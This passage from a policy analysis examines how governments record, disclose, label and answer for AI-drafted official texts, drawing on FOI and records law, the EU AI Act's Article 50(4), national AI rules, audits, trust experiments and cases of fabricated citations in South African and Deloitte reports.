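The more developed rulings come from private lawsuits, in which each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, argues that American courts are applying their existing rules on documents and privilege to prompts, and cites a December 2025 ruling in a music company's case against Anthropic. Tsao (2026), in *The Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts*, warns companies that they may have to disclose their employees' prompts and the outputs. An American company may therefore have to give prompts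 to its opponent in a lawsuit, while a government agency could withhold similar prompts from a person whose benefit it stopped.

Whether prompts are privileged depends partly on when they were written. Fisher Phillips' *Can Your AI Chat History Be Used Against You in a Lawsuit?* reports that in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman who had used the tool to help draft filings in her own employment case. By analogy, a department could probably protect the prompts its lawyers used to prepare a defence. It would have a much weaker claim for the prompts that produced the original decision, because they were written before anyone had sued.

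Courts and requesters may also need the whole conversation. The D.C. Office of Open Government (2026) cites a 2020 case in which a federal court treated an exchange of text messages as one record, because single messages lose their context. The same applies to chats with an AI system, where a prompt such as "Make it firmer" means little without the draft that came before it.

In the UK and the EU, people whose own details went into a prompt can also use data protection law to ask for a copy of their personal data. If a prompt describes a visa applicant's savings, for example, she can ask for that information without having to show that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the policy exemption. But the UK has an exemption for immigration control, and here too the department can only copy what it has kept.

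### One briefing under three sets of rules

Suppose an official has to brief a minister on free bus travel for under-18s. On Monday she asks the department's chat tool why other governments have rejected the idea, but never uses the answer. On Tuesday she uploads a consultant's report, which puts the cost at 40 million a year, and types, "Two pages for the minister. Lead with the benefits and keep the cost to one line." On Wednesday she emails the tool's draft to a colleague, who corrects a figure. On Thursday she sends the final text to the minister, who approves the scheme. In the American versions of this example, the briefing goes to a cabinet secretary or the head of a state agency.

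| | US federal agency | Washington State | UK department |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday's prompt** | Probably not a record. She may delete it, and a citizen is unlikely to see it. | A public record with transitory value. A citizen may get it if it still exists. | She has no general duty to keep it. If the tool saved it, FOI applies. |
| **The report and Tuesday's instruction** | The agency keeps the report. It can probably delete the instruction once the draft exists. | The agency keeps both, probably for as long as its other papers on the policy. | The department keeps the report. The instruction survives if the tool or the official saves it. |
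| **The shared draft** | Sharing probably makes it a record, but the agency can destroy it once the final text exists. | The agency probably keeps it with the policy papers. | It survives in the email system for as long as the department's own policy provides. |
| **The final text** | The agency keeps it but may withhold the advice in it. | The agency keeps it, and a citizen can probably get it after the decision. | The department keeps it, and a citizen can get it if the public interest favours release. |

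The report is the easiest item to obtain, because the department commissioned it and has its own copy, and uploading a document does not change its status. A citizen can request it in all three places, subject mainly to exemptions for the consultant's commercial secrets. In the UK, the policy exemption also stops covering statistics that informed a policy once the government has made its decision, so the 40 million figure should be released even if the advice around it is withheld.

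Access to the draft and the final text depends more on timing. Washington State exempts preliminary drafts and recommendations from disclosure while officials are still deliberating, but its courts have held that the exemption ends once the agency implements the policy. Once the buses are free, a resident can compare the machine's draft with the final briefing. Federal law protects advice even after the decision, generally for 25 years, unless the secretary expressly adopts its reasoning. A British requester has to persuade the department, and then perhaps the ICO, that the public interest in seeing the advice outweighs the need to give it in private. This is easier to argue after the decision is announced.

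Monday's prompt matters least, and the public would lose almost nothing if it were deleted. Tuesday's instruction is worth keeping because without it, a citizen with the report and the final text can see that the briefing gives 40 million a year a single line, but she can't tell whether the official asked for that or the tool did it unprompted and the official failed to notice. The two cases need different remedies. In Washington State, the instruction should still be on file. In the UK, that depends on how somebody configured the software. Under the federal memorandum, the official could probably have deleted it on Tuesday evening, two days before the secretary read the briefing.

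## Disclosure labels, registers and rules for officials

An applicant is unlikely to ask for the prompt behind her refusal letter unless she has reason to think there was one. A department can give her that reason by labelling the letter as written with the help of software, as Canada's immigration department did at the foot of Kémy Adé's refusal. It can also publish a register of the AI tools it uses and what they are for, and give its staff rules on when they may use a tool and what they must check.

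A register might show a journalist that the visa department has a summarising tool and a drafting tool, but the applicant can't learn from it whether an officer used either on her case. She can learn that from a label, but not how often the tool makes mistakes. Good staff rules might have kept the invented contradiction out of her letter, but she will probably never read them and may have no way to enforce them.

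### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations, including ministries and newspapers, to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or body holds editorial responsibility for the publication. Some uses by the police are also exempt.

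The labelling duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and text generated before then needs no label. Companies that make generative systems must also put a machine-readable mark in the output, though they have until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems already on the market. A ministry can't rely on that mark, because readers must be able to see the ministry's label without special software.

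On 10 June 2026, the European Commission announced a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical steps for complying (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). A ministry that signs the code can cite it as evidence of compliance, while one that doesn't has to show compliance some other way and may get more questions from regulators.

In its 20 July guidelines on the duty, the European Commission (2026) says a text is "published" if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, which excludes private correspondence and internal documents. Under the guidelines, matters of public interest include public administration, public health and the justice system. The duty therefore covers a ministry's web page about a new benefit, but not a briefing to a minister or a letter refusing someone that benefit, even if nobody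 read the letter before it went out.

Other parts of the Act do little to fill this gap. Makers of chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. That duty applies only where the chatbot communicates with a person directly, so it does not cover a caseworker who pastes a chatbot's answer into an email. Organisations must also tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system, but for benefits and visas this duty may not apply until December 2027.

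### Whether the exception covers nearly every ministry text

The exemption from labelling AI-generated text appears to cover most ministry publications, because ministries rarely publish anything without clearance and are legally responsible for what they publish. One of the European Commission's examples of an exempt text is an AI-generated safety warning that a public official approves before a civil protection agency sends it out. A weather institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning without such a review has to label it.

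But human review under the guidelines involves more than clearance usually does. It means "deliberate examination of the substance" by people who know the subject, and it must include checking the facts. Grammar corrections, cursory approval and review by another AI system do not count. If staff use AI to make substantive changes after sign-off, the exception no longer applies. The ministry should also publish the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, whether that is a person, an office or the ministry itself.

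South Africa's draft AI policy would have been a good test of the EU's labelling rule if an EU ministry had published it. The Cabinet had approved the draft, which looks like editorial control, but nobody seems to have checked the references. The text would therefore probably have failed the requirement to check facts, and so needed a label. The department would surely have published it without one, because it presumably believed its own process was adequate.

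The main weakness of Article 50(4) is that the ministry judges its own review, and a ministry that has reviewed a text badly is unlikely to realise that it needs a label. A reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote the text, or how well anyone checked a machine's draft. Ministries will probably claim the exception for reviewed text for nearly everything they publish, though on the Commission's reading they will not always be entitled to it. That reading does not bind the courts, which could accept a lighter check.

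The duty may still be useful when something goes wrong, because a regulator can ask who checked the text and how. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for the EU's own institutions. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but a ministry has no turnover. The Act also lets each member state decide whether and to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

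### The European Commission's own use of AI

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked the Commission for more openness than Article 50(4) requires. The Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides* (2024) examined three AI tools that the Commission was developing or buying. One would help staff answer thousands of complaints a year alleging that national authorities had broken EU law, partly by drafting replies. The Commission said its case handlers would stay in full control of those drafts.

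Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, suggested that the Commission consider telling complainants when AI had helped to prepare a reply, and whether it had helped with research or drafting. She also suggested a public register of the Commission's AI systems. These were suggestions, not a finding that the Commission had done anything wrong. She doubted that human oversight could ever be comprehensive, because staff who fully repeated the machine's reasoning "would lose any efficiency gains".

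The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the Ombudsman in November 2025 about the Commission's response to a request for documents. The response contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the council, said that public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in a public document and name the tool, even if staff had assessed the output. The Commission replied that it had its own GPT tool and clear staff guidelines, and that "there is always human oversight". Thorough oversight would be a reason not to label the document under Article 50(4), but Shrishak's proposal would remove that exception.

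The Ombudsman's office has since dealt with AI use by outside experts who assess applications for EU money. A company believed that the experts' use of AI had made the evaluation of its proposal unfair. The Ombudsman found no reason to investigate the evaluation itself, because the agency running the programme had explained it clearly, but opened an inquiry into the rules on evaluators' use of AI. On 30 October 2026 O'Reilly's successor, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve how it records that use (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026). Without a record, neither a company nor the agency can show whether an evaluator used a chatbot.

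### What governments tell their own staff

The British government issued a framework for generative AI in January 2024 and replaced it with the AI Playbook in February 2025. Three months later it launched the AI Knowledge Hub, a collection of principles and guidance for civil servants, which Lloyd told Parliament supersedes the Playbook. Asked what measures ensured accuracy when civil servants used AI for policy advice and official letters, she pointed to large pilots that produce evidence on how well AI performs. Such pilots can show that a tool is usually right, but they don't catch mistakes in individual letters.

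The UK also has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that departments use to tell the public what a tool does, how it affects decisions, who oversees it and which senior official is responsible. Since February 2024, central departments have had to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. A department could argue that a general drafting assistant does neither, because an officer makes the decision and the tool only drafts the letter.

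Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. A department must rate a system's impact on a four-level scale and publish the assessment. It must also give people notice before a decision and a meaningful explanation afterwards. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. A separate, less strict guide on generative AI advises staff to check what a tool produces and to be open about having used it. It also warns that such tools may not be suitable for administrative decisions.

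Australia's policy on AI in government requires each federal agency to name an accountable official and publish a statement about its use of AI. A second version, which took effect in December 2025, also requires agencies to keep an internal register of AI uses and assign a responsible owner to each use that the policy covers. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget focuses on "high-impact" AI, such as systems that are a principal basis for decisions on benefits. Agencies must test these systems, train the people who oversee them and offer a way to appeal. New Zealand relies mostly on non-binding guidance.

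| | Tell the recipient or public | Verify the output | Name someone responsible | Keep records | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, Article 50(4)** | Label on published text, unless exempt | Needed for the exception | Needed for the exception | No separate duty | National regulators, or the data protection supervisor for EU bodies |
| **UK** | Public record for some tools, but no general duty to label letters | Advised | Yes, in each public record | Existing records code | Government itself |
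| **Australia** | Statement by each agency | Advised | Yes | Existing archives law | Government itself |
| **Canada, directive** | Notice before a decision and explanation after it | Testing and quality checks | Yes, a senior official | Yes | Treasury Board, which issued the directive |
| **US federal** | Yearly public inventory | Testing and oversight of high-impact AI | Chief AI officer | Federal Records Act | Office of Management and Budget |
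| **New Zealand** | Advised | Advised | Advised | Public Records Act | Nobody, for the guidance |

The last column matters most to someone who has received a bad letter. Outside the EU, the bodies that can act on a breach of these AI rules are mostly part of the government that broke them. An applicant may be able to cite a breach as evidence that a decision was unfair or unreasonable, but generally can't win just because an officer ignored the guidance.

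Record-keeping depends heavily on laws that predate chatbots. The British minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the existing records code applies to government use of language models, but that whether a department keeps such information will "vary depending on the technology used" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Australia will add one enforceable disclosure duty on 10 December 2026, when its privacy law starts to require privacy policies to describe certain automated decisions.

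### What Ontario's auditor found

Ontario has a binding directive that requires officials to use AI transparently, securely and accountably, and a playbook that explains it. The Auditor General of Ontario examined what officials did in practice and reported that 244 of the roughly 400 AI websites that public servants visited had a security score of five or less out of ten, which the audit counted as unsafe. The ministry in charge had not blocked access to many of them.

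The ministry could see which sites staff visited but not what they did there, so it would not have known if an officer had pasted an applicant's health card number into a public chatbot. It had counted how often staff used the approved tool, Microsoft Copilot Chat, but had set no target for its use and had not analysed why they preferred other sites. Even the approved tool lost its data protection if staff opened it in another browser without signing in to their work account.

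Officials also failed to apply the directive when they bought AI. The directive tells ministries to choose systems that are trained on representative data and whose results can be explained. But Ontario bought a face-matching system to verify people's identity for online services, and the system did not show how it reached its decisions. In its own report, the vendor called its test group of 214 people "too small". The ministry did not challenge this and had no plan for better testing.

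Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, set no minimum score for accuracy when it chose the AI scribes that write medical notes. Bidders needed 371 points out of 530, and a bidder that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have reached 437. Five approved vendors had not submitted risk and privacy assessments that the tender required.

The Ontario audit shows that a government can have sensible written rules without the means to know whether staff follow them. Part of the problem was that the ministry had a procedure for endorsing an AI project but had not yet decided who would track the project afterwards. The audit did not sample letters to see whether anyone had checked them, so it does not measure how often Ontario officials send out unread drafts.

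### How complete the registers are

Registers have tended to start nearly empty. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the UK's standard became mandatory that February. Departments then published a batch of records, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 in January 2025. American agencies have listed far more uses, but when Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined 20 agencies' inventories in 2023, it found that 15 contained incomplete or inaccurate data.

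Canada launched a public register of federal AI systems in November 2025 with more than 400 entries from 42 institutions. The register is a serious attempt at coverage, but the number of entries, like the American counts, does not measure how widely staff use the tools.

Officials compile registers from the uses they know about, so the registers omit unofficial use. In Ontario, a register of approved tools would have missed nearly all of the staff's generative AI use. Governments could check their registers against network records like those the auditor used. These records would miss use on personal phones, but they would reveal the most obvious gaps.

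### What labels do to trust

Several experiments have tested how people react when someone admits to using AI, and most found that people judge that person less favourably. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments in which people judged professors, managers, designers, investment funds and others. In each, people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. Students trusted a professor 16% less, for example, when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading.

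Disclosing the use of AI lowered trust even when the wording was changed or disclosure was compulsory. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. This gives officials a reason to disclose if they expect to be found out and to keep quiet if they don't. If a department automatically labels every machine-drafted letter, its staff no longer have that choice.

People seem to infer more from a label than it states. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the US and UK. An "AI-generated" label made readers rate headlines as less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Readers apparently assumed that no human had been involved. A benefits claimant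 might likewise take "AI supported the drafting of this letter" to mean that a machine had refused the claim.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) found that labelling a message as written by an AI or by a human expert made no significant difference to how far it persuaded readers or how accurate they thought it was. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans were given AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

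These results conflict on whether a label lowers a text's perceived accuracy. Perhaps this is because readers of a headline have little to judge except its source, while a full message also gives them reasons. A refusal letter is more like a full message. If it is fluent and gives specific reasons, the label at the bottom may not lead many recipients to doubt those reasons, though they may think worse of the department.

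None of these experiments used real decisions about the people taking part. *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?* (2023), by Kreps and Jakesch, came closer by testing replies from American legislators to constituents. People could react well to AI-written replies that a human had overseen, especially compared with generic automatic ones, but clumsy AI replies damaged their confidence. The quality of a reply seems to matter at least as much as the disclosure that AI wrote it.

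### Whether a label is worth the loss of trust

Supporters of labels say that people have a right to know how the state treats them, and that they can't decide how much to rely on a letter without knowing how it was made. Critics answer that a label frightens people without helping them to check anything. If a department puts the same label on 1,000 machine-drafted letters, 50 of which contain a serious error, the label doesn't show which 50 are wrong. If it lowers trust, it also does so among the 950 people whose letters are accurate.

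That objection holds for a reader who has only the letter, but it is much weaker once she complains. An applicant in England needs some reason to suspect a tool before she can ask a judge for the prompt, and a label gives her one. An ombudsman who receives 30 complaints about labelled letters can look for a common fault in the tool, whereas without labels the complaints look like separate mistakes by 30 careless officers. The loss of trust is also a poor argument for secrecy, since people who trust a letter only because they don't know how the department wrote it may be trusting it too much.

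Labels would do more if they also helped the recipient to check the letter. *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2023), by Toff and Simon, found that people trusted news less when a label said AI had generated it, but that listing the sources behind the article largely removed the penalty. For a visa refusal, the equivalent would be a list of the documents the tool had read. O'Reilly's suggestion that the Commission say what kind of help AI gave would also correct the assumption that AI did everything. A useful label might read:

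> Software summarised your employer's letter of 3 March and your bank statements, and drafted this refusal. The officer named below compared the draft with both documents before deciding. You can ask for a copy of the summary and tell us within 14 days if it is wrong.

An applicant who receives this label knows which documents to compare with the letter, whom to ask about the result and how to correct the summary. The label's second sentence states what the officer did, so a court can test it. But a department that printed that sentence on every letter by default would repeat the mistake in *Chetcuti*, in which the minister signed a stock statement that he had considered information nobody had provided. The drafting tool should add the sentence only after the officer has opened both documents and recorded what they show.

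## Who answers when a machine-drafted text is wrong

When a label on a letter names an officer, an applicant knows whom to write to, but not what that officer owes her if the letter is wrong. "Responsible" can mean that someone caused the error, is to blame for it, has to explain it or has to pay for it, and these may be four different people.

The invented contradiction in the visa case had several causes: the software, the officer who missed the error, whoever wrote the standard prompt, and the manager who set a target of 40 letters a day. But people are to blame only if they did less than anyone could reasonably expect of them, and an officer with 11 minutes for a thick file may have done all that was possible. Answerability is the duty to explain the error to a forum such as a court or parliament, and the head of the department has that duty even if she was on holiday when the letter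 went out. The department, and therefore taxpayers, usually pay to put things right, as taxpayers did for most of the cost of Robodebt.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because the people who build and run them can't predict what they will do. Applied to the visa letter, the argument runs as follows:

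1. People are responsible for an error only if they intended it or could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody intended the letter to contain an invented contradiction.
3. Nobody could have foreseen it, because a language model writes each letter anew and even its developers can't predict the words.
4. So nobody is responsible for the error.

The third premise is true only of a single sentence in a single letter. If 5% of a tool's drafts contain a serious error, the chance that 100 drafts are all sound is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Nobody can tell in advance which applicant will get a bad letter, but a department that has tested its tool knows that some will. That is normally enough for blame, just as a bus company that never services its brakes is to blame for a crash even if it couldn't predict which bus would crash.

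Some of the gap in responsibility remains. A department might test a tool thoroughly, give its officers time to read each file, and still send out a letter with a new kind of mistake, for which perhaps nobody is to blame.

Even then, public law holds the office responsible, whatever tool the official used. The Bombay High Court quashed the assessment of KMG Wires without finding out where the three invented judgments came from. Australian laws that let a computer make a decision generally treat it as the decision of a named office-holder. In both countries the court asks whether the decision was lawful, and the office must defend it or have it set aside. The first premise is therefore about blame, and a department can't use it to avoid explaining or correcting a letter.

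*Pintarich* is an awkward exception, because the Australian tax office avoided being bound by its own letter by showing that nobody had made a decision. An office also can't feel shame or learn to read more carefully. If a department concedes every case and changes nothing, as Australia's did for years under Robodebt, holding it responsible for each error doesn't make the next one less likely.

### Many hands and the nearest human

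The problem of many hands that Bovens describes goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who asked in 1980 which of the many officials behind a government's act are morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that punishes people for things they could not have known about. He also rejected blaming everyone, because that makes no distinction between an official who wrote a lie and one who only booked the meeting room. He would ask instead what difference each official's act or omission made and whether compulsion or ignorance excuses it, though ignorance does not excuse an official who should have found out.

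Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described a nearly opposite danger in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the human closest to a complicated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its designers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame for misreading the state of the reactor. A panel light had suggested that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. A fluent letter can similarly mislead a visa officer by looking like the work of someone who has read the file.

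When many hands produce a text, blame can spread so thinly that nobody feels any. In a crumple zone, blame falls on one person, often the one with the least power to change the system. Both can happen at once if a department disciplines a caseworker but never asks who set the target of 40 letters a day.

### The Home Affairs suspensions

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs had to publicly assign blame for material a machine had made up. TechCentral reports that the Cabinet approved the department's revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection on 3 April 2026. The news site News24 then found hallucinations in 102 of the paper's 148 references, according to Briefly News.

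On 30 April the Department of Home Affairs suspended a chief director in the unit responsible and said it would suspend a director involved in the drafting the following Monday. In its statement, *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, it also apologised and withdrew the reference list. It appointed one law firm to manage the disciplinary process and another to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released. It promised to add AI checks and declarations to its approval process.

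The department announced no action against anyone more senior than the chief director. The suspensions were precautionary, not findings of guilt, but the department picked out two people before its lawyers had established how the references got into the paper. Both people may well deserve blame. A chief director is also a senior manager, so this is an imperfect example of Elish's crumple zone.

On Thompson's test, though, the others who approved the paper are hard to excuse. Someone who looked up five of its references at random would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 102. They could have done this without understanding AI or knowing that the drafters had used it. The communications department also suspended two officials over its draft AI policy. When members of parliament asked whether the blame could end there, the minister, Solly Malatsi, admitted to "both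 a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", as Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports.

Home Affairs kept the white paper itself. It said that the references were not cited in the text, that someone seemed to have generated them and attached them afterwards, and that the policy was therefore "not materially affected". This is plausible, since a list added afterwards cannot have shaped the policy. But the defence is damaging, because it means that someone made the Cabinet's policy look scholarly after it had been worked out. The defence also relied on the department's initial review of its own work.

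Seven months later, the department does not appear to have published the outcome of either case. On 30 November it announced that it had dismissed four officials for serious misconduct, bringing the total in its anti-corruption campaign to 102, according to SAnews' *Home Affairs dismisses four officials for serious misconduct* (2026). The announcement does not mention the white paper. Leon Schreiber, the minister who had championed the paper, was still in office and said that South Africans deserve a department that "holds its own officials to account". South Africans can't judge whether Home Affairs did so over the white paper until they know what the two officials did, who else approved the references and what the second law firm found in the older documents.

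### When a contractor wrote the report

Governments also publish reports that they pay others to write. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its system for penalising jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The department published Deloitte's report on 4 July 2025. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and falsely attributed a quotation to a federal court (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

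An academic noticed the errors, and the press reported them in August. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) told Deloitte that the allegations were serious and asked for a response by the end of the day, according to correspondence the department published. Deloitte supplied a revised version that disclosed its use of a tool based on one of OpenAI's models. The department had licensed that tool, so it could hardly treat the AI as entirely the contractor's responsibility. Deloitte returned $97,587 of a $440,000 contract, or 22%, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release about evidence to a Senate committee. Deloitte sent the department a letter of apology on 14 October (Deloitte, 2025). The report needed further corrections in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted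 Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte about $1.6 million for a 526-page plan to address its shortage of nurses and doctors. Paoli reports that the plan drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from made-up papers and credited real researchers with work they had never done. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Deloitte said that it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations" and that its corrections did not affect the findings. That last claim is difficult to accept unless someone redoes the cost-effectiveness analysis with real sources. No refund had been made public when Paoli wrote in late November 2025.

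The 2023 contract did not mention AI, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM, so the province could not easily claim a breach. The province's procurement agency added terms on AI risk to its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after a local news outlet exposed the citations. It revised its tender documents on 15 January 2026, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Bidders must now say whether and how they intend to use AI.

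This is an improvement, because a firm that conceals its use of AI is now breaking a promise to the province. But a bidder can truthfully declare that it will use AI and still cite a source that doesn't exist. A province that wants accurate reports would do better to withhold the last payment until the firm has supplied a copy of every source and someone has opened each one. The province would have to pay for that work, an expense it presumably hoped to avoid by hiring consultants with a reputation for care.

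Contractors seem to face lighter consequences than officials. Canada's federal government kept a contract worth up to $1.1 million for Deloitte to advise it on using AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors* (2025). The government had signed the contract before Deloitte admitted the citation errors, and said that penalties would apply if the firm broke its terms. Shepherd, a public policy academic at Carleton University, told Medicine Hat News (2025) that a federal employee who handed in work with errors like these would face a reprimand "at the very least".

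A refund settles the matter only between the firm and the government. The department chose the firm, accepted the report and published it on its website, so it still has to explain the report to parliament and the public.

### Answers to parliament

Ministerial responsibility is the convention that a minister answers to parliament for everything the department does. It has seldom required ministers to resign over their officials' mistakes, although people often think it does. In 1954, after officials had mishandled the sale of farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset, the British Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, set out what the convention requires. A minister must defend officials who followed orders or policy, and must accept responsibility for an ordinary mistake and correct it. The minister need not defend an official who behaved reprehensibly without the minister's knowledge, but must still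 tell Parliament what went wrong. Under the current Ministerial Code, ministers must also give Parliament accurate information and correct inadvertent errors as soon as they can. Only those who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to offer to resign.

Civil servants have always drafted ministers' answers, and a minister who reads one out has not usually researched it. A machine-drafted answer can therefore meet the convention if it is true and the minister stands by it. But it can also defeat the purpose of asking. When a member of parliament asks how many asylum summaries failed a quality check, somebody in the department has to count them, and may discover that there are too many. A model given last year's answers can instead produce a paragraph about the department's commitment to quality without anyone counting the failures.

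*Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reported in August that, according to Irish departments, civil servants may use certain AI tools but not to generate answers to TDs, the members of the lower house. The rule goes back at least to June 2023, when the National Cyber Security Centre advised public bodies not to use generative AI for parliamentary questions, letters from the public or drafting policy, according to a minister's written answer published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2025). Departments have good reason to want AI's help, since TDs ask tens of thousands of questions a year.

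The ban would be hard to enforce. Ireland's later guidelines allow AI to draft reports, according to The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports*. An official can copy a paragraph from such a report into an answer without breaking the rule. eolas Magazine reports that at least one Irish department encourages staff to use Copilot Chat and makes them "100 per cent responsible" for what it produces, but doesn't record what they use it for. If a TD suspected that a machine had written an answer from such a department, the minister could cite the rule but would have little evidence that anyone had followed it.

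Patsy McGlone, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, asked departments whether they had used AI to help draft legislation or policy in the past year. The Executive Office, which serves the First Minister and deputy First Minister, said that staff used approved tools to draft and refine briefing materials (McGlone, 2026, *AQW 44967/22-27*). The Department for Infrastructure had given Copilot Chat to all its staff and a more advanced version to 109 of them, but replied that it "does not hold information on the individual use of AI" (McGlone, 2026, *AQW 45093/22-27*). That reply may be accurate, but a minister can't answer to the Assembly for how the department writes its policies without being able to find out.

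### What an injured person can recover

Suppose a scientist loses a £40,000 post because of a refusal letter that contains invented job duties, and a court quashes the refusal a year later. She gets a new decision and perhaps her legal costs. English law doesn't award damages merely because a decision was unlawful, so she would have to prove a separate wrong, and the obvious ones would be hard to prove. For negligence, she would have to show the department owed her a duty of care, which English judges are reluctant to find when officials exercise statutory powers. Misfeasance in public office requires an official who knew that the act was unlawful and would probably harm her, or was recklessly indifferent to both. Most officers who trust a bad draft are only careless. An officer who knows that the tool invents facts and signs 200 letters unread might come closer to misfeasance. Human rights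 law allows damages, but only if the refusal breached one of her protected rights.

Compensation is mostly no easier to get in other countries. The American Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue federal agencies for relief "other than money damages". South Africa's statute on administrative justice lets courts award compensation only in exceptional cases. French courts, by contrast, treat any unlawful decision as a fault for which the state can be liable. But a claimant normally gets nothing if officials could lawfully have made the same decision, so an applicant whose savings really were too small would lose.

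Data protection law may offer a better route to compensation in the EU and the UK. False job duties in the scientist's file are inaccurate personal data, and the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss or distress that a breach causes. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that claimants must prove actual damage, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. The scientist would still have to show that she lost the post because of the false duties. This route works better for invented facts than for omissions, because a summary that leaves out important facts can mislead even if everything in it is accurate.

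Some governments compensate people for official mistakes without a court order. Australia's federal scheme for "detriment caused by defective administration" covers losses that arise when officials unreasonably fail to follow their own procedures, or have no proper procedure to follow. Sending a machine-drafted letter unchecked is a good example of failing to follow procedure if the rules require officers to check each draft against the file. But payment is discretionary, and the agency that made the mistake usually decides the claim. The Ombudsman can investigate a refusal to pay and recommend that the claim be reconsidered.

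Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman can recommend compensation for injustice caused by maladministration, which includes carelessness and delay as well as unlawful acts, but the government doesn't have to pay. In March 2024 the Ombudsman found that officials had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s that their state pension age was rising, and suggested between £1,000 and £2,950 each. The government apologised that December but declined to pay. An ombudsman is still the best forum for many people who receive an incorrect official letter, because complaining is free and the complainant doesn't have to prove a tort. A department is also more likely to compensate one person than a few million.

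South Africa's withdrawn AI policy proposed an insurance fund to compensate people harmed by AI, modelled on the country's fund for road accidents, according to The Citizen. Such a fund would suit cases with a real responsibility gap, because it could pay people without anyone first having to prove blame. It would need to charge each department for the harm its own letters cause, because otherwise careful departments would subsidise careless ones and none would save money by checking more.

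The payments need not be large to change how a department behaves. In the earlier example, officers let through 2,000 seriously wrong letters in every 100,000. Suppose five more minutes on each draft would reduce that to 500. At £25 an hour, the extra time would cost about £208,000, or £139 for each of the 1,500 bad letters prevented. A department would therefore save money by giving officers the extra time if it had to pay £150 for every bad letter, but would only add to its costs if it paid nothing.
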